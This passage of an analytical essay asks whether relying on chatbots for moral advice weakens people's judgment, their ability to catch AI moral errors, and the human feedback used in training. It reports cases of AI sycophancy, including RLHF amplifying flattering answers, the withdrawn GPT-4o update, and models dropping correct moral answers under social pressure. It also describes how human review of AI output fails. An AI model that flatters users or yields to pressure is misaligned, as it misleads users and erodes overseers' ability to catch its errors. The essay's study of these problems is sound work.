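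There is even some evidence that AI can help people acquire a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 examinations each did without AI after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, though more than a third of the timings were missing. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught these doctors to look carefully. But with only three doctors per group, one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference, however many patients each examined.

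### How much of this applies to moral judgment?

Of the three possible effects, lower effort seems the most likely to carry over to moral judgment, because it depends little on the skill involved. Liu and colleagues found signs of it in both arithmetic and reading. A person used to getting a moral verdict in ten seconds may likewise give up sooner on a dilemma that needs an hour's thought. But the participants in those experiments had nothing at stake in their answers. Ruth has to face Owen on Monday, which gives her a reason to think about what she will do.

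There is good evidence that using AI for schoolwork can keep students from acquiring skills, but moral practice is harder to avoid. A student whose chatbot does her mathematics exercises may do no other mathematics that week, but she will still face moral problems in everyday life. The same amount of AI use would therefore probably reduce her moral practice less than her mathematical practice, unless she takes all her hard moral problems to the chatbot.

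Atrophy has the weakest support, even for the skills that researchers have studied. The experiments on fractions were too short to show it, and studies of experienced doctors have produced conflicting results. Moral judgment could still be more prone to atrophy than polyp detection, but showing that would require a study of moral judgment.

Differences in feedback also make the comparison harder. A student can find out at once that her answer is wrong, and a doctor can learn from a laboratory test whether the growth he removed was an adenoma. Ruth may never learn whether she was right about Owen, so she would be slow to repair any decline in her judgment. But with poor feedback she also learns less from each dilemma she works through alone, so she may lose less by skipping one.

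Colonoscopy does resemble Ruth's problem in one important way. A doctor who misses an adenoma gets no sign of it on the screen, just as Ruth got no sign that she had forgotten the patients. Both have to keep looking for something that may not be there. If AI makes doctors worse at this, it might also make people worse at noticing whom a moral argument leaves out. The conflicting results on colonoscopy are therefore more relevant than the clearer ones on fractions.

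Moral judgment also has no agreed score, unlike a fractions test, where solving fewer problems clearly means doing worse. If someone gives a different moral verdict after six months of AI advice, her judgment may have got worse or better, or she may just have changed her mind. A study that counted every change as a loss would report atrophy whenever a chatbot had persuaded someone.

### What would a direct test look like?

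Researchers could avoid the scoring problem by testing what people notice rather than which verdict they reach. Before the study, they could ask a panel of people with different moral and religious views to read each case and list what any decent answer would have to mention, then keep only the points that nearly everyone listed. Panel members might disagree about whether Ruth should report Owen, but they would probably all mention the patients. This test would cover the part of moral judgment that failed in Ruth's case, but it would leave out other parts, such as how well people weigh competing reasons, which is much harder to score.

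The team could recruit about 1,100 adults who have rarely asked a chatbot for moral advice, since regular users might already have lost some of their ability. Each week for six months, everyone would consider two written dilemmas and one of their own. Half, chosen at random, would ask a chatbot for a verdict each time. The other half would write down their own verdict and reasons, and would agree not to use AI for moral questions. People might cheat, but the researchers could check with something like the tool Cheng and colleagues built, which lets people donate an analysis of their chat history. If an ethics board objected to encouraging a habit that could do harm, the team could instead recruit regular users and ask half to stop, which would show whether judgment recovers.

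Everyone would take the same kind of test at the start, after three months, after six months and a month after the chatbot group stopped using it. In a supervised session without AI, each person would read 20 new cases, say what mattered in each and give a verdict with reasons. Like Ruth's message, some cases would give the facts about an affected group without drawing attention to its interests. The researchers would rotate sets of cases between people so that an unusually hard set at the end could not be mistaken for a decline in judgment. The scorers would not know who had used the chatbot.

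To separate lower effort from lost ability, the researchers could randomly choose half the cases and pay people for each relevant point they noticed in them. If the chatbot group fell behind only in the unpaid cases, its members could still do the work but had stopped making the effort. If they also fell behind in the paid cases and scored below their own starting level, that would be good evidence of atrophy. If they stayed at their starting level while the other group improved, they would only have missed out on practice. At the end of each session, the researchers could also show people the panel's list and ask them to rank the points. A person who had mentioned the patients but ranked them lower than in an earlier session would be showing a change in values rather than lower effort or lost ability.

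An existing trial gives some idea of how large the groups should be. In *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students*, students who took a four-week ethics module scored 0.75 standard deviations higher on judgment about AI ethics than students on the usual coursework, and they kept part of the gain four weeks later. The trial didn't involve taking advice from an AI, but it shows that researchers can measure a change in ethical judgment over a few weeks. A gradual loss through disuse would probably be smaller than the gain from teaching people what the test measures. With 400 people finishing in each group, the proposed study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.8 points if scores on the 20 cases had a standard deviation of 4 points. Recruiting 1,100 people would allow for about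 a quarter to drop out.

A close match between the groups in the paid cases after six months would count against atrophy, but only if the confidence interval excluded a deficit of more than 0.2 standard deviations and the chat records confirmed that one group had relied on AI and the other had not. A statistically insignificant difference would not be enough, because it could still be consistent with a sizeable decline, as the Norwegian trial's result is. Quick recovery after people stopped using the chatbot would also be some evidence against lasting atrophy, though people can sometimes relearn an old skill quickly.

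People might rely on chatbots for years, not just six months, so the team should keep testing some participants every year. It would also need a separate study of people who are still learning to judge for themselves. For example, it could follow students through two years of pharmacy training and compare how much their moral judgment improved with and without AI advice. The comparison is necessary because students who used AI could improve every year and still end up well behind those who didn't.

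## Would weaker judgment lead people to miss an AI's moral errors?

Claim 4 says that people whose moral judgment has faded catch fewer of an AI's moral errors. Even clear evidence that judgment fades would not settle this claim, because checking an answer is a different task from working one out. A reviewer with intact judgment can also fail at checking, because she has to notice a fault and then be willing to object to it.

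### Noticing a fault and objecting to it

Psychologists use signal detection theory, which treats noticing and objecting as separate quantities, to study how people pick out a faint signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI systems and have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs.

On this account, every answer seems suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong answers seem more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some good answers look odd. Her sensitivity is how well her suspicion separates wrong answers from good ones. Her threshold is how suspicious an answer must seem before she objects. Atrophy would lower her sensitivity, while over-reliance would raise her threshold, so she would accept answers she had some reason to doubt.

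Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 moral answers, 50 of which are wrong. If she detects 80 percent of the errors, she misses 10, and if she detects 60 percent, she misses 20. Reducing her detection rate by a quarter therefore doubles the number of errors she misses. For a very good reviewer, an even smaller decline, such as from 98 to 96 percent, also doubles the misses.

Finding out why she got worse requires looking at how she treats the 950 good answers, not just at the errors she missed. The table compares four invented reviewers, starting with one who wrongly objects to 10 percent of good answers.

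| Reviewer | Misses, of 50 wrong answers | Objects to, of 950 good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and alert | 10 | 95 |
| Has lost sensitivity | 20 | 95 |
| Has raised her threshold | 20 | 29 |
| Approves a quarter of answers unread | 20 | 71 |

These figures assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good and wrong answers. Sensitivity, usually written d′, is then the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

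d′ = z(share of wrong answers she objects to) − z(share of good answers she objects to)

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The skilled reviewer has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The reviewer who has lost sensitivity has a d′ of 1.53, and the one who has raised her threshold still has 2.12.

The reviewer who leaves a quarter of the answers unread has a d′ of 1.69, which looks like mild atrophy, although she judges the rest as well as ever. A low measured sensitivity therefore can't show by itself that someone has lost an ability. To find out, researchers would have to give people a reason to read carefully and see whether the score recovers.

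### Calling an answer wrong when people disagree

The example assumes that someone can tell which 50 answers are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an analysis of the European Union's AI law, shows how hard that can be. Suppose a company sells a hiring system that defines fairness as meeting minimum selection rates for minority groups. An employer buys the system and appoints someone to oversee it. It is unclear whether she has to accept the seller's definition. If she doesn't have to, a court would struggle to say whether the AI had biased her decision, because nobody has settled what an unbiased decision would have been.

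Still, people with different values can often agree that a moral answer is wrong. The chatbot may be inconsistent, for example if it excuses Owen when Ruth tells the story but condemns him when a patient does. It may miss a clearly relevant fact, as it did with the vaccine patients. Or its advice may break a rule that nearly everyone accepts, such as the one against faking safety records.

On some questions, the chatbot would pass all three tests whichever answer it gave. Whether Ruth should warn Owen before she reports him may be one. A reviewer who objects to the chatbot's answer there is expressing her own view, so a reviewer who doesn't object hasn't missed an error. A shift in values also weakens some tests more than others. Someone whose values have moved towards the chatbot's can still spot a contradiction, but she may not notice a breach of a norm she no longer believes in.

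### Wrong answers that people could have caught

Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured how readily people accept wrong answers from an AI. Both used questions with provable answers, and neither tested moral judgment.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. These participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong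 advice 79.8 percent of the time.

People with a chatbot rejected wrong advice more often than correct advice, but they still accepted about four out of five errors. In many cases they could have solved the puzzle themselves, which makes this over-reliance in the strict sense. The 121 people without a chatbot got 45.8 percent of the answers right. Those with one got only 31.5 percent right on the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, even counting the times they didn't consult it. They were also more confident than the people without a chatbot (77 against 65 on a scale of 100), and those who faced more puzzles with wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

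In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave tried to make participants more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2 versus 87.6 percent), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

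Hardly anyone becomes a much better reasoner over seven puzzles, so most of these people probably already had the ability and had not been using it, like the invented reviewer who approves answers unread. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which showed people that the chatbot sometimes made mistakes. Ruth gets no such feedback on her moral questions. Even with both the money and the feedback, people accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

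A reviewer who is unsure about an answer can also decline to judge it, but AI seems to make people much less willing to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant was asked six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their language model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants without AI declined 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who could consult it. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared without being requested, and the rate fell from 35 to 1 percent.

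When people weren't paid for accuracy, those who had AI answered correctly 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for those who didn't. So some people with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed, rather than using it only to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Paying for accuracy helped a little. In the later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In one experiment that repeated these terms before every question, payment reduced the number of times people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. It also raised the share of questions they declined from 2 to 8 percent, and the share they got right from 11 to 16 percent. But paid participants without AI declined 41 percent of the questions. In an earlier experiment that stated the terms only once, payment had no significant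 effect on how often people declined.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity". They also argue that participants can't have been sensibly relying on a good tool, because the tool was usually wrong. But participants did not know it was wrong, so relying on it could still have been sensible. Leading models often answer most of the six questions correctly, so someone who has found chatbots reliable about films has a decent reason to trust one about a football strip. Ruth may have equally good reason to trust her chatbot after two years of mostly sound advice. Such trust makes sense for someone who wants good advice, but it is a bad habit in anyone whose job is to find the chatbot's mistakes.

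### Would people be more careful about morals?

People might check moral answers more carefully than answers to puzzles, because they care more about moral questions and often already hold firm views on them. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), 230 people read moral judgments by humans and by early ChatGPT-era models, and showed a bias against the AI when deciding whether they agreed. But a general distrust of AI makes a reviewer quicker to reject every answer, so she catches more errors and also rejects more good answers, without getting better at telling them apart.

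There is also reason to expect people to be less careful. Absurd reasons may put people off moral advice, but Landes and colleagues suggested that people otherwise accept whatever seems good enough. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) uses the same idea to interpret its finding that a chatbot's counterarguments changed people's verdicts on trolley dilemmas.

Research on unfair hiring and lending comes closer to testing moral judgment than research on puzzles does. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received fair recommendations and others discriminatory ones. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased.

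These professionals went against the AI almost half the time, but their objections had nothing to do with whether it was discriminating. One likely reason is that they judged one case at a time. There may be a good reason to turn down a single qualified woman, and the unfairness becomes clear only when someone compares her with the men the AI accepted. A person with excellent moral judgment could approve every recommendation and never see the pattern. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

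In a similar American study, 528 people screened equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, they chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured either group, they favoured that group too. They could evidently choose even-handedly on their own, so their bias came from following the AI rather than from a lack of ability. But both studies asked people to pick candidates, not to judge whether moral reasoning was sound.

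### Do better moral reasoners catch more errors?

Claim 4 depends on a link between how well people make moral judgments on their own and how many moral errors they catch in an AI's answers. No published study appears to have measured both in the same people, so there is no direct evidence for the link.

The nearest evidence comes from the puzzles. Shaw and Nave gave participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In their first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice fell by about three quarters for each standard deviation increase in test score. The second experiment found no relation between scores and following the chatbot's advice, but that analysis counted correct advice as well as wrong. If the first result carries over to morals, better moral reasoners should catch more moral errors. It might not, because the arithmetic that solves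 the bat-and-ball puzzle also shows that the chatbot's answer is wrong, while catching a moral error may take a different skill from moral reasoning. Ruth, for example, could be good at weighing loyalty against duty and still not think of the patients.

Expertise may also fail to make people more willing to object. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) finds that the way an AI presents its help can change how much evidence people, including experts in the subject, require before they decide. Two reviewers could have the same overall accuracy while one let through far more errors, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice.

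Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could score how well people judge new moral cases without AI, then ask them to pick out the faulty ones from a set of chatbot answers. The faults would have to be ones that people with different values recognise, such as a contradiction or a failure to consider someone affected. If people with high scores caught more of the faults without rejecting more of the sound answers, the link between moral judgment and catching AI errors would hold.

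### What if the models judge as well as people?

A sceptic could accept all this and reply that missed errors hardly matter if the AI rarely makes any. In the example with 1,000 answers, if the model gave 25 wrong answers instead of 50, people would still miss only ten errors after the detection rate fell from 80 to 60 percent.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) provides the best evidence for this reply. It uses a collection of ethical dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should cover. Earlier researchers had scored models' answers against these checklists, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write their own checklists. In a sample of 100 cases, the checklists from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' points. In a further comparison of 11 models, points found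 only in the models' checklists outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' by more than two to one.

Ruth didn't ask for a checklist, though, and when the same three models gave ordinary answers, they scored only 68 to 72 percent against the philosophers' lists. Zhu and Lazar reply that a good answer organises the relevant points and doesn't have to include them all. That is fair, but a model that would put the patients on a checklist can still leave them out of its advice, which is the fault in Ruth's case.

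The checklist test may also be too easy. Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on a phone, covered 81.2 percent of the philosophers' points, while Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6 percent. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. It could also mean that a long list of general considerations will match most of what any philosopher writes, especially since another AI model judged the matches.

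*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested the ability that failed in Ruth's case. Six models and some members of the public responded to 12 short moral cases from published research. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses on five points, including which response better identified what mattered morally. No model did significantly worse than the public on any point, and four models did better at identifying what mattered.

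The team then prepared 12 unpublished cases, removing morally loaded wording and mixing the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and the other three did about as well. The team estimated that the weakest, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41 of every 100 comparisons with a member of the public. Models may have seen the published cases in training, and writers of such cases also tend to leave out irrelevant facts, which makes the relevant ones easier to identify. Ruth's message was more like the new cases, because it mentioned the vaccinations without saying that anyone might be in danger.

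The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because the researchers chose the best human answer to each case. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models of that time often failed to notice moral concerns in a text, especially concerns about loyalty and sanctity. But members of the public compared the answers in Kilov and colleagues' study, so if an answer left someone out and they didn't notice, the study would have recorded no fault.

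Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and the judges rated their answers no higher than the public's. Nobody asked the philosophers to find faults in AI answers, so they might still be better than the public at that. But a company can't assume that hiring a few philosophers would solve the problem.

Models' verdicts can also change when the facts stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 disputes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of the verdicts, roughly as many as would change if the models were given the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3 percent. The changes were most common in ambiguous cases, so many of these verdicts may have been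 close calls rather than mistakes. But Ruth tells her story once and gets one confident answer, so she can't tell whether it was a close call.

A user who suspects a mistake may argue with the chatbot, but she can't necessarily tell from its reply whether she was right. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then told them that experts or most people favoured one answer, without giving reasons. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2 percent of their wrong answers when the favoured answer was right, and abandoned 31.8 percent of their right answers when it was wrong. On moral questions the two rates were almost equal, at 36.8 and 37.1 percent. A model that changes its answer to a moral question may therefore be responding only to pressure.

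These moral results need some caution. Before any pressure, the models got only 50.3 percent of the moral questions right, no better than guessing, so they had no good answers to lose. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48.6 percent, yet people in Kilov and colleagues' first experiment preferred its analysis to the public's on four of the five points, so the format of the questions may explain part of the result.

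The evidence suggests that good models can match ordinary people on many moral questions but are less reliable when nobody has pointed out what matters. Even a reviewer who makes more mistakes than the model can catch some of its errors if she overlooks different things. But her objections will often be mistaken. The skilled reviewer in the example catches 40 wrong answers and also objects to 95 good ones, so only 30 percent of her objections are justified. If the model improved until only 5 answers in 1,000 were wrong, she would catch 4 of them and object to about 100 good ones.

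This is the strongest point in the sceptic's favour. If her objection replaced the model's answer each time, she would now do far more harm than good. If it only prompted someone to take a second look, it would lead to 100 unnecessary checks for 4 errors found, which may be well worth doing when each error would otherwise reach thousands of people. But a company may stop reading complaints if 96 percent of them turn out to be mistaken.

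The reviewer may also lose interest. If her suspicions nearly always prove groundless, she has good reason to raise her threshold for objecting, and she will object less as the model improves. Over-reliance could therefore weaken correction even if nobody's moral judgment fades. Shaw and Nave's participants had lost no ability, yet they accepted about four out of five of the wrong answers they received. If people checked moral answers in the same way, about 40 of the 50 errors in the example would get through, and a loss of moral judgment could let through at most 10 more.

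Over-reliance should be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. Within a single session, money and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, but a 20-cent bonus can't restore a lost ability.

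## How do people's moral judgments enter later AI training?

A moral error that Ruth misses affects only her and the people around her unless her approval influences how the developer trains its next model. Claim 5 is that it does. People's moral judgments enter training through user feedback like her thumbs-up, and also through paid raters' comparisons, written principles, expert testing and the text that people publish. OpenAI says that the reward signals it chooses and the weight it gives each one shape how a model behaves, but its account doesn't give the weights. Outsiders can therefore work out which routes an error could take into a model, but not how much each route matters.

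### From choices to rewards

Suppose a developer shows people two answers to Ruth's question, one that mentions the vaccine patients and one that leaves them out, and asks which is better. It then trains a preference model to give each answer a score, or reward, that predicts people's choices. In the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

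P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of that difference. It equals 50 percent when the rewards are the same and approaches 100 percent as A's reward pulls ahead. Rearranging the formula gives the reward gap that the preference model should learn from people's choices:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 80 percent of raters pick the answer that mentions the patients, they favour it by four to one, so the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

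The developer then trains the chatbot to earn higher rewards without moving too far from where it started. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this step in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. β measures how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high rewards. The table applies this to an invented chatbot that starts out mentioning the patients half the time.

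| Raters who pick the sound answer | Reward gap | Sound answers after training with β = 1 | Sound answers after training with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 77% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 23% |

With β = 1, the share of this chatbot's answers that mention the patients matches the share of raters who prefer such answers. Stronger training makes the chatbot favor the majority's preferred answer by more than the raters do, whichever answer that is. If the share of raters who pick the sound answer falls from 80 to 60 percent, training still improves the chatbot, but by less. At 40 percent, training makes it worse, and stronger training makes it worse still.

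The damage also depends on how consistent the chatbot's answers were before training. If it had started out mentioning the patients 99 percent of the time, the worst training in the table would have raised omissions only from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 100. As Shapira and colleagues point out, preference training changes little when a model already gives the same kind of answer nearly every time. Biased raters therefore do the most harm on questions where either answer was likely before training.

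### Random mistakes and shared ones

Random mistakes weaken the training signal but can't reverse it. Suppose raters who would normally pick the sound answer 80 percent of the time get bored and guess on half the comparisons. They now pick it 65 percent of the time, and the reward gap shrinks to 0.62 but still favors the sound answer. The developer could make up for the smaller gap by training a little over twice as hard, though this would also amplify every other preference in the data.

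Shared mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose some raters judge answers mainly by how kind they are to the person asking, and so choose the answer that leaves out the patients 80 percent of the time. If these raters make up half the pool, the reward gap falls to zero. If they make up two thirds, only 40 percent of choices favour the sound answer and the gap reverses. Collecting more comparisons from the same pool would only measure the wrong preference more precisely.

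Atrophy could lead raters to make the same mistakes. A rater who doesn't notice that the patients are missing from an answer will choose by what she does notice, such as warmth or fluency. In the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in a dispute less often, and people rated those replies more highly. If answers that leave someone out tend to be more pleasant, raters who have lost the ability to notice the omission will all favour those answers. A value shift could do this more directly, because people who have taken their values from a chatbot will tend to share its mistakes.

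Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about raters who work under stress. The usual method treats each choice as a noisy reading of one stable preference. If working conditions push raters' choices in the same direction for a long time, averaging doesn't remove the effect, even when the raters work independently. If their errors are also correlated, extra raters add less information than their number suggests. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the average of 1,000 raters is only about as precise as the average of 10 independent ones. Developers often check quality by measuring how much raters agree, but this doesn't detect mistakes that the raters share.

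Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. They don't claim that stress has biased any particular chatbot, and they don't discuss reliance on AI. But the same statistics apply to anything that influences many raters at once, as a popular chatbot could. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Paid raters

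A developer that pays people to compare answers chooses whose judgment to use. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the quality of such work depends on how a company selects, trains, tests and pays its raters, and on how it designs the task. This gives a developer several ways to limit the effect of a general decline in moral judgment. It could reject applicants who fail to notice when an answer obviously leaves out an affected party, or tell raters to list everyone an answer affects before they choose. Making the list might help even raters whose own judgment had faded, because they would have to take the step that Ruth skipped. But such instructions help only with faults that someone at the company has already thought of.

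Paid raters also usually judge other people's problems. Ruth likes Owen and would be relieved to hear that she needn't report him, but a paid rater reading her message has no such stake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own questions, because they share any misconceptions in those questions. They haven't tested this, but it is a plausible reason to trust independent raters more than users.

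Loss of moral judgment among ordinary users can still affect this route, because raters are ordinary users outside work. But if raters rely on AI no more than the general public does, this loss is unlikely to reverse the signal. The usage studies suggest that only a minority of people routinely settle moral questions with a chatbot, and in the example above, the reward gap reversed only when more than half of the raters shared the fault.

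Preference models can favour bad answers even without any loss of human judgment. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available preference models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. For each question, they had a chatbot write 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The responses that endorsed the mistake got a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The team then had a chatbot write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on the questions where the preference models favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

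The preference models therefore favoured the correction on most questions, but over the full set of questions, a chatbot was more sycophantic after preference training than before it. Raters could also look up the answers to these questions. They may find it harder to resist an agreeable answer to a moral question, such as whether loyalty to Owen matters more than his colleagues' safety checks, because they cannot look up the answer. Shapira and colleagues did not test moral questions.

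### Users' ratings

Ordinary users' moral judgments enter training most directly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings overrepresent the people most at risk of losing independent moral judgment, because the users who rate a chatbot's moral advice are those who asked for it, whereas anyone can be a paid rater. Even if few people rely on chatbots for moral verdicts, they could supply a large share of the ratings on moral answers.

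Sharma and colleagues found that, in their sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held for all three kinds of distortion, including when users handed over their value judgments, and was consistent across subjects.

Users' ratings were well below average in conversations with signs that the AI had actually distorted their value judgments or actions, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to whether users realised what had happened. The signs of distorted value judgments and actions often included regret, while users who had come to believe something false mostly kept believing it.

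The low ratings are therefore less reassuring than they look. If a conversation usually counts as a distorted value judgment only when the user regrets it, such conversations are almost bound to get low ratings. The result shows that users penalise the harm they recognise, but it doesn't show how much of the harm they recognise. If their judgment faded, they would recognise less harm, and some conversations that now get a thumbs-down would get a thumbs-up.

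Users may also have liked these conversations for harmless reasons. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up might reflect gratitude for help with a painful problem rather than approval of the verdict. Sharma and colleagues also could not know how the same users would have rated a different answer.

To find out whether training would encourage such answers, the team tested a standard preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts with the help of AI, choosing ones especially likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and a stronger Claude model judged which were disempowering. Picking the responses that the preference model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies by much.

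The preference model evidently favored such replies less than users' ratings would suggest, so other qualities it had learned to reward may have offset the preference for them. But it did not penalize them either. The prompts were deliberately unrepresentative, and the judge was inconsistent, sometimes classifying two replies with the same advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

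The test measured whether the chatbot took over people's decisions. If a user asked it to make a value judgment for her, a direct answer, such as telling Ruth to report Owen, counted as disempowering even if it was right. The results therefore help show whether training encourages people to rely on AI, but not whether it rewards moral errors.

### What happened with GPT-4o

Sharma and colleagues warn that users' ratings could create bad incentives if developers train on them. OpenAI had already trained on such ratings for the GPT-4o update it had to withdraw in April 2025. Two days after completing the release, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the instructions the model receives with every conversation. It began the full withdrawal the next day.

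OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer post on 2 May, it blamed users' ratings only in part. The update had also changed how the chatbot used its memory of past conversations and given it fresher data. OpenAI thought these changes had caused the problem together, although each had looked beneficial on its own. It said that ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers.

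OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the sycophancy went away. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

Users' approval helped to train the updated model and then helped to persuade OpenAI to release it. In the trial before the launch, the company looked at users' ratings, which version they preferred and how much they used it. A fault that users can't recognise, or that they enjoy, can get through both training and a trial like this. OpenAI had no separate test for sycophancy at this stage, and it hadn't specifically asked its hands-on testers to look for it.

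OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when users like the model. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide when bad advice backfires within weeks, as it might if a chatbot wrote an angry message for someone to send to her sister. It wouldn't help the vaccine patients, since Ruth may remain satisfied for years. Blocking a launch on expert advice is more promising, because it doesn't depend on what users notice. OpenAI also said it had learned how many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

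### Written principles and public consultations

Written principles depend mainly on the judgment of the people who draft and approve them. OpenAI (2024) introduced its Model Spec as part of an effort to improve its models "using human input". Much of that input comes from within the company. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. Anthropic thanks external reviewers for their comments on Claude's constitution.

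The public influences these documents partly by complaining. OpenAI lists public feedback among the usual reasons for updating the Model Spec and says it has led to many changes. If ordinary people's moral judgment declined, they might notice fewer of the document's faults and so complain about fewer. OpenAI might then take the lack of complaints about a principle as a sign that it was working.

Some developers have also asked the public directly how an AI should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public deliberate online, and researchers turn the results into a list of principles and train a language model to follow them. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries were each shown between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their rankings.

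OpenAI compared these rankings with those of an AI model told to apply the Model Spec. The two agreed about 80 percent of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political or sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The company turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, so the participants' role was advisory.

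Agreement of 80 percent is encouraging if people judge independently of the AI. But if their values had moved towards the chatbot's, agreement would rise even if neither had become wiser. Participants also chose among answers that OpenAI had prepared for them. If all four answers had left out the vaccine patients, ranking them could not have revealed the omission. Participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, so someone who thought of the patients could have mentioned them, but that would have required the same ability that Ruth failed to use.

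A good principle doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and users' ratings can undermine principles that users didn't help write. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI says its models may depart from the document if training lags behind a new version, fails to cover an unusual case or accidentally teaches the opposite of what the company intended. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

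### Expert testers

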